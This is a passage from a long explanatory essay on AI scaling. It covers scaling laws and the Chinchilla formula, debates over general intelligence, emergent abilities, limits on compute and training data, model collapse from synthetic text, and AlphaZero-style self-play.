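| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
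| SimpleQA (facts from memory) | 6.7% | 16.8% |

The smaller model was nearly as good at mathematics but recalled well under half as many facts, much like the smaller of DeepSeek's two models. The gap on the science test was in between, probably because its questions require both reasoning and specialised knowledge.

A comparison with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it came out in February 2025, is more extreme. GPT-4.5 does not reason at length before answering. It scored 62.5 per cent on SimpleQA, about nine times gpt-oss-20b's score. Yet the two have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, at 137.6 and 136.8, although the smaller model's position is quite uncertain. Two very different kinds of system can therefore have similar scores for general capability on this index.

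Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wants developers to take this separation much further. In June 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters designed to give up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. It might not have memorised when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and could look up the date. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, he guessed that a billion parameters might eventually be enough for such a model. He also suggested that a good memory may hold models back, because they can often rely on something they have seen before, while children remember details badly and have to find general patterns.

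Knowledge is hard to separate from reasoning because people use facts when they reason. A chemist who has never heard of a reaction will not think of looking it up, and in Dendral, specific rules about measurements narrowed the search more than first principles did. A cognitive core would need to know at least what kinds of knowledge exist and when they might help. How much knowledge that requires is unknown, and the science scores above suggest that losing knowledge still lowers performance at current model sizes.

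In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues examined where language models' reasoning comes from. They asked two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. For each answer, they estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had contributed. The method, called influence functions, approximates how the probability of the answer would change if a document had counted slightly more in training.

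For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of factual questions, but for only about 7 per cent of reasoning questions. The influential documents differed from one factual question to the next, whereas a document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others. Many of the influential documents for these problems explained the method or contained code that carried it out.

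These models evidently did more than look up answers to the mathematical questions, but they still relied on having read how to do the calculation. Lenat and Feigenbaum would count that as knowledge, since their knowledge principle covers methods as well as facts. The study therefore supports a separation between facts and procedures, which is narrower than a separation between knowledge and reasoning. It covers only short, familiar kinds of calculation, so it doesn't show how models find a method that nobody has written down.

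Another way to test the separation is to damage a model and see what it loses. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a network's parameters that seemed to serve individual memorised passages and kept the parts that many inputs share. The models lost most of their ability to recite training text but kept most of their ability to reason logically. They also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Arithmetic may depend partly on memorised results, as it does for people who know their times tables.

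On this evidence, developers can remove many facts from a model without removing its ability to reason, but nobody has shown that they can remove nearly all the facts. Even if a cognitive core succeeds, developers might still need large models. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because developers need large ones to turn messy internet text into better training material for small ones.

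### The dispute over generality

LeCun said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people seem general to themselves only because they do not notice the problems they cannot grasp. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be best at everything, but said that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the same is roughly true of large AI models. He added that people have invented chess and built airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

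LeCun answered that their disagreement was mostly about words. He said a trained person with an endless supply of paper could carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly slow at most possible problems.

Neither standard is much use on its own. Hassabis's standard, generality in principle, doesn't distinguish a brain from a laptop, because even a simple computer with enough memory can run any program. LeCun's is too strict, because most of the problems he has in mind have no pattern that any learner could find. A chess program and a human both fail at nearly all of them, yet only the human can learn to cook. The useful measure in practice is how quickly a system learns across the problems people care about, which is close to Chollet's definition.

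*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, reaches a similar position. It proposes replacing AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. It predicts that specialised systems will do this better than one system built to be good at everything. This removes the comparison with a "general" human, but it leaves open whether adaptability is itself a general factor, so that a system that learns chemistry quickly also learns law quickly, or whether developers will need many kinds of adaptability.

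### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

The writer Mike Brock argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) that even if everyone agreed on what intelligence is, nobody has shown that it comes in amounts. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that the amounts of a quantity must add up, as lengths do, as well as have an order. An IQ score only shows how far someone is from the average of a group, so a person with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Brock compares this with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

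Brock mainly criticizes a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If intelligence has no unit, nobody can say whether it grows with the logarithm of resources or in some other way, or whether returns to scaling are diminishing. Suppose that three models, each costing ten times as much as the last, score 130, 140 and 150 on some index, so that progress looks steady. If we relabelled the scores 1, 10 and 100, the order would be the same but progress would seem to be accelerating.

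Epoch AI's index is less arbitrary than the Mohs scale. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a given rise in capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the model's starting capability. In the imaginary example above, going from GPT-4o to GPT-5 turns odds of 1 to 2 into odds of 7 to 1, a fourteenfold increase. But the steps have this meaning only if the formula is right, and a stretched scale with a matching formula would fit the scores just as well.

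Brock's argument weakens graphs of progress towards superintelligence more than it weakens the idea itself. Deciding whether a system outperforms every human expert in a field requires only ranking their performance. Deciding whether it "far exceeds" them requires a measure of the gap, but people can often express that in ordinary units, such as the time a system takes to prove a theorem or the number of patients it misdiagnoses. Those units differ between fields, and the evidence so far provides no natural way to add them up.

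## Scaling parameters and training compute

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a historical reason to expect larger systems to perform better. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power eventually outperformed methods built on human expertise. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical programs did better than programs that contained human knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

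Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Expert knowledge improves a system quickly, but the benefit levels off, whereas methods that can use more computing improve whenever the price falls. He names two, search and learning. The history of Cyc fits his account well, but language models fit it less neatly because they learn mostly from records of what people have already discovered, and Sutton wanted systems that could make discoveries as people do.

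The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen makes a stronger claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. The hypothesis is that simple neural units and learning algorithms will produce intelligence if developers apply them to varied enough experience at a large enough scale. GPT-3 was broadly similar in design to GPT-2 but had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

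Gwern's explanation is that training finds shortcuts first and general methods later. A network can start by memorising sums that appear in its training text. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 81 million of four-digit numbers, so memorising every sum takes about 100 times as much memory for each extra digit. A procedure for addition needs much less. With enough text and a large enough network, the procedure becomes the more efficient way to predict the answers, and training should eventually settle on it. Gwern expects the same to happen with more abstract skills, including learning itself.

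*larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". Language models have since proved famous conjectures, so the post was wrong about what they could do. It is less clear that it was wrong about the effect of size alone, because developers had also trained those models to reason at length.

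Genewein and colleagues accept that learning and planning can both be seen as search, but they point out that just giving a search more compute fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 35. A thousand times the compute therefore extends the search by only about two moves, one for each player. Chess programs became strong because their makers also found ways to skip hopeless lines and to judge a position without playing the game to the end.

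Shortcuts like these depend on priors, or assumptions about which possibilities are worth checking. Priors make a search faster, but they can also limit it. If a chess program never checks queen sacrifices, no amount of computing will let it find a win that starts with one. Genewein and colleagues conclude that more computing improves a given kind of system only up to a point, after which researchers need new ideas. Large networks learn many of their priors from data instead of getting them from programmers, which probably raises that limit but doesn't remove it.

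### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law, in which multiplying the parameters, data or compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. For example, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5 per cent, as long as there was plenty of data. For a given number of parameters, the network's shape, such as its number of layers, made very little difference.

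"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, they should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Over the next two years, developers built larger models but kept training them on roughly 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion.

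*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) showed that the large language models of the time were too large for the amount of text they had been trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 networks and concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5 per cent, over seven points more than Gopher.

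The two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues mostly trained very small networks and did not count the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small network. They also chose some training settings that suited larger networks better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice held up under various changes to their analysis.

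### Working through the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues expressed their results as a single formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give:

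1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and the same data, the result is:

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.163 ≈ 1.89

The extra parameters shrink only the second term. Even an infinitely large network would have a loss of about 1.85 if it were trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens. Reducing the loss from 1.94 to 1.89 raises the average probability that the model gives the correct next token from about 14.4 per cent to 15.1 per cent, using the geometric average over the text.

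Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered that the published constants were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart, working out each network's loss from the colour of its dot, and the formula fitted these points badly. Most of the misfit came from rounding the constants for publication. Even the unrounded ones were somewhat off, because the algorithm that Hoffmann and colleagues used to find them had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The table compares the two versions:

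| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10 | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |

With the published constants, extra data lowers Chinchilla's loss more than extra parameters do, and the best ratio for a model with Chinchilla's training compute is about 70 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, the two help about equally and the best ratio is about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio for Chinchilla, and it agrees with their two other estimation methods. The correction also raises the floor, so further scaling could lower Chinchilla's loss by at most 0.16, rather than 0.25.

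The ratio of 20 minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, though it is often treated as a general rule. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it will be cheaper to run. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter counting all of its parameters, or about 670 counting only the active ones.

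Such formulas can be accurate over a long range. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that scaling laws are local descriptions of experiments, not theorems, and can change outside the range where researchers fitted them. Kaplan and colleagues already knew that their laws could not hold forever. At around 10²⁴ operations, their compute law predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed, so at least one had to fail by then. V4-Pro's pretraining took about ten times as many operations.

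### A million times the compute

When researchers fit a power law without a floor, they nearly always find that loss falls with training compute raised to the power of about −0.05. To halve the loss, a developer would then need to multiply compute by

2^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this rate of improvement is remarkably bad. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most other activities, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring far more than a noticeable improvement. He describes the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and thinks AI developers were impressed because they saw how much more they could afford to spend. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he pointed out that halving the error a second time would take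 another millionfold increase in compute.

The arithmetic is right, but the total loss makes scaling look worse than it is. Much of that loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which sets a floor no model can get below. On the corrected constants, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, but about 50 times as much, split evenly between parameters and data, would halve the part above the floor. A curve approaching a floor would bend away from a straight power law, as Ord notes that Hoffmann and colleagues' results do, though he reads the bend as a sign of even worse scaling. Still, each halving takes about 50 times as much compute, and a developer could make that increase only a few times.

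Another reply is that a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Kaplan and colleagues compare loss to economic growth, which can be smooth even though it results from particular inventions that can't be seen in the overall figure. Ilya Sutskever has used the example of a detective novel whose last page names the murderer. Suppose the book has 100,000 tokens and a better model gives the right name a probability of 90 per cent instead of 10. That improvement might require a good understanding of the plot, but it would lower the average loss over the book by only about 0.00002.

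Ord accepts part of this reply. He says the effects of AI on the world, including the money it earns, may grow much faster than technical measures of its quality. The first model reliable enough to do a job unsupervised might be worth far more than one that falls slightly short.

### From lower loss to new abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described several abilities as emergent, meaning that they were present in larger models but not in smaller ones. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If important abilities appear this way, tests on small models can't show what the next large model will be able to do.

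Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will answer about 3 per cent of questions correctly. At 80 per cent per digit, it will answer 33 per cent correctly, and at 95 per cent, 77 per cent. The underlying skill can improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement looked gradual. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

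This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because a model's usefulness can rise suddenly even if its underlying skill improves gradually. Someone adding up invoices needs every digit to be right, and one wrong step can invalidate a proof.

Scoring may not explain every case either. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth measures. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss, which suggests that loss mattered more than the number of parameters. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models by placing all the models on a common scale of general ability.

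Predictions of performance on particular tasks remain unreliable, however. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reported in 2025 that results followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of the cases they examined. A company can therefore forecast its next model's loss quite well without knowing which new tasks the model will be able to do. This is an important gap in the case for reaching superintelligence by scaling, because no scaling law identifies a loss at which a model would outperform every human expert.

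### What larger models have brought

GPT-4.5 was a prominent test of whether making a model larger was still worthwhile. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, an earlier model that also answered without reasoning at length, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts from memory) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
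| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, so scaling still improved performance. But the small reasoning model did better on every test except factual recall, at a much lower price. OpenAI charged developers $150 for a million tokens of GPT-4.5's output, 15 times its price for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months. Its successor, GPT-5, scored considerably higher on Epoch AI's index, though Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it.

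Some developers have continued to build larger models. DeepSeek's biggest model had 671 billion parameters at the end of 2024, and its V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion in 2026. V4-Pro's clearest advantage over the smaller V4-Flash was in recalling facts. The companies with the strongest models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress up to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra came from size.

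More training compute no longer necessarily means a larger model or longer pretraining. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. The formula for loss covers only pretraining. Genewein and colleagues also expect model sizes to grow more slowly than compute, because long reasoning takes a lot of compute in very large models.

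### How long compute can keep growing

If the three trends behind the growth of effective compute continued for a decade, better chips (1.5 times a year) would multiply it by about 58, higher spending (2.5 times a year) by 9,500 and better algorithms (3 times a year) by 59,000. Together, at a rounded rate of tenfold a year, they would multiply it by ten billion. All three yearly rates are uncertain. For instance, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which would more than double the tenfold combined rate.

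The growth in spending is the hardest to sustain. If a company spent $1 billion on chips for a training run today, ten years of growth at this rate would bring that to $9.5 trillion, about a third of the yearly output of the United States. No company could spend that much unless AI had already enlarged the economy enormously. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, or about three-million-fold in a decade.

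Those two trends aren't guaranteed either. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. AI systems might eventually supply much of that labour, but some limits are physical. When a developer spreads a larger network over more chips, moving data between the chips can take more time than the calculations.

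In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Electricity was the tightest limit, while the supply of chips would have allowed a training run four to five times as large. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with the roughly one gigawatt that a large nuclear reactor supplies.

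Performing 2 × 10²⁹ operations would cost about $440 billion at two dollars per chip-hour and the efficiency assumed earlier for V4-Pro. If chips improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for four years, this would fall to just under $90 billion, still far more than any past training run has cost.

Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 400 times as large, and developers would reach that size in a little over four years if training compute kept growing at its recent rate of fourfold a year. If a developer used all of the increase for pretraining, the corrected formula implies that the loss above the floor would fall by about two-thirds, which is a large improvement by the standards of these formulas. But the developer would need about 20 times as many parameters and 20 times as much training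 data, and there may not be enough text available.

### Algorithms that need scale

Multiplying the three growth factors treats better algorithms as a separate source of progress from more hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the two are not entirely separate. They trained small networks with and without several well-known improvements to find the source of an earlier estimate's 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying the improvements' separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but combining them gave only a 7.9-fold reduction because their benefits overlapped.

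The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory, with transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The gain grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves of loss against compute and estimated that an LSTM would need 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models.

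Adding further estimates brings the total gain by 2023 to 3,360 times. The switch to transformers and the later correction of the balance between parameters and data account for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale. These totals are much less certain than the experimental results, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

The result complicates Ord's argument. He assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach each level of quality by the same factor and leave the poor returns to scale unchanged. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested fit this assumption, but transformers also increased the gain in quality from adding more compute.

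It also means that a slowdown in hardware could slow measured algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what this would mean for a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms while the amount of hardware stays almost fixed. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient, but at the scale of the 2025 model they might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

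Davidson considers this a small correction because he thinks companies compare algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He admits he is guessing how they measure progress, and asks them to publish the data. Even a small correction could build up. If the gap in his example recurred every year, progress over five years with fixed hardware would be about a quarter of what the uncorrected figure suggests.

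Scale-dependent algorithms also make it harder to separate the strong scaling claim from the weak one. Transformers would have brought little benefit without the hardware to train large ones, and the same hardware would have improved LSTMs much less. If the next important idea also helps only at large scale, researchers with small budgets may test it and see little benefit. The companies with the most computing power would then be the most likely to recognise its value.

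## Scaling data

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030. At Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that run would need about 820 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Whether developers can close that gap depends on how much usable text exists and what else a model can learn from.

### How much usable text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, suggests that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

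250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three figures are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimated total is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion that allows for this uncertainty.

They then adjusted the estimate for quality and repetition. Much of the web is junk, and filtering experiments suggest that, after removing duplicates, developers can use only 10 to 40 per cent of it without making the model noticeably worse. The estimate also assumes that training a model on good text more than once is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives the result as roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For example,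 a fifth of 510 trillion would be worth about 300 trillion if repetition tripled its value.

Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year and had reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a forecast of computing power and concluded that a single training run would probably use the whole stock in about 2028, and very likely by 2032. This would happen about a year sooner if developers trained smaller models for longer. Genewein and colleagues still relied on this projection in 2026.

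Published training sets have recently grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. In Epoch AI's list, they grew from 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later. At that rate, they would have reached 86 trillion after another year, but DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro in 2026. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, the Chinese company Z.ai used 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, up from 23 trillion. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure seems to be inferred from the model's training compute, so it may include repeated or generated text.

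The slowdown may mean that these companies are short of good text, or only that they now get more from using compute on later stages of training. The developers of the strongest models don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies have reached the limit.

Other sources of human data wouldn't postpone a data shortage for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this data would gain developers only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly, and would badly violate users' privacy. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

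### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth by training about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. The largest read 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a copy that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula:

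equivalent fresh data = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R ÷ 15)))

Training a model on the same text four times is worth as much as training it once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes a benefit from repetition, so developers can't add the full benefit again.

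The formula also leaves out overfitting. With enough repetition, a model learns details of its training text that don't help it predict anything else, and its loss on new text rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the usual loss formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R × N ÷ U, where N is the number of parameters, so it is larger for bigger models and smaller for bigger collections of text.

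They tested the change by training the models that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and the same compute. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between.)

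Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a token on its second pass is worth 87 to 102 per cent of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for those trained on 300. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers who enlarge their models without finding more text will therefore gain less from repeating the text they have.

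They could also spend the extra compute in other ways. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited compute. The usual approach of using larger models and more passes over the text eventually made the loss rise. They prevented this by penalizing large parameter values up to 30 times more strongly than usual, which discourages overfitting. With that penalty, the loss of a single model approached 3.43 as its size increased.

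Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better still. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual training method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these methods, even with unlimited compute. They also trained one small model to imitate eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit. *q0* (2026) tries to reduce the compute needed by taking several versions of a model from one training run instead of training each separately.

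These results suggest that ordinary pretraining gets much less out of text than it could. But V4-Pro's training set was 165,000 times as large as the one in the main experiment, and the prediction that the savings will continue at larger scales is an extrapolation.

### Training on text that models wrote

Language models can easily produce enough text to train other models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But another model may not learn anything from this text.

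In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described what they called model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Sampling explains much of this. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand new documents. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the next model, trained only on these documents, cannot learn it. Rare material therefore disappears first, and each generation of models adds its own errors to those it inherited.

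Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out the same year that developers have no reason to throw the human text away. In their experiments with small language models, loss rose from one generation to the next when new text replaced the old. When each generation trained on the original text plus everything written since, loss stayed level or fell slightly. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaces the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error when the data accumulates.

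That means generated text need not ruin later models, at least when developers keep their original data, but it doesn't show that such text improves them. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can, using the same 200 million tokens of web text as before. They had another model rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, then trained on a mixture of the original and rewritten versions. This lowered the loss on ordinary web text as much as having 1.48 times as many real documents would have, although the benefit levelled off by 32 versions. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised the figure to 1.80.

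Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on trillions of tokens, did the rewriting, so some of the gain may come from text that was in Llama's training data but not in the smaller model's. Kim and colleagues don't think this explains the whole gain. They had to use an outside model because their own were too weak to follow instructions.

A company behind the leaders can use the same method. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a Korean language model whose 8.2 trillion training tokens include text written by stronger open models. The company with the strongest model has no better one to learn from, so it must improve its own model's output before training on it, and it needs a way to tell which outputs are improvements. Unsorted machine text may be unwanted, and DeepSeek tried to remove mass-produced pages from V4's web data, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI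 pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, is the clearest case of a system that generated its own training data and went far beyond human ability. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting with the rules and no human games. Its training repeated the same steps:

1. A neural network takes the current position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first, these outputs are essentially random.
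2. A search uses the outputs to explore possible continuations, 800 times for each move. It starts with the moves that the network favours, then concentrates on those that lead to positions with good estimates.
3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search tried it. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices, and its estimates move closer to the actual results.
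5. The program plays more games with the adjusted network.

Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60 per cent and a quiet move 10 per cent. The search finds that the capture loses a rook two moves later, so it spends 70 per cent of its attempts on the quiet move. Training then pushes the network's probability for the quiet move from 10 towards 70 per cent. In similar positions, the network then favours such a move immediately, so the search can look further ahead. Researchers call the fourth step distillation because it trains a fast network to reproduce the result of a slow search.

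AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero replaced human data with computing, but it learned inefficiently, and its enormous experience would count heavily against it under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

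The method depends on the rules of the game as both a perfect simulator, since the program can calculate exactly what position follows any move, and a perfect verifier, since the rules determine who won.

### Practice on tasks with a verifier

Language models can practise in a similar way on problems whose answers a program can check. The model might write 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. Trying many solutions corresponds to AlphaZero's search, and adjusting the parameters corresponds to distillation.

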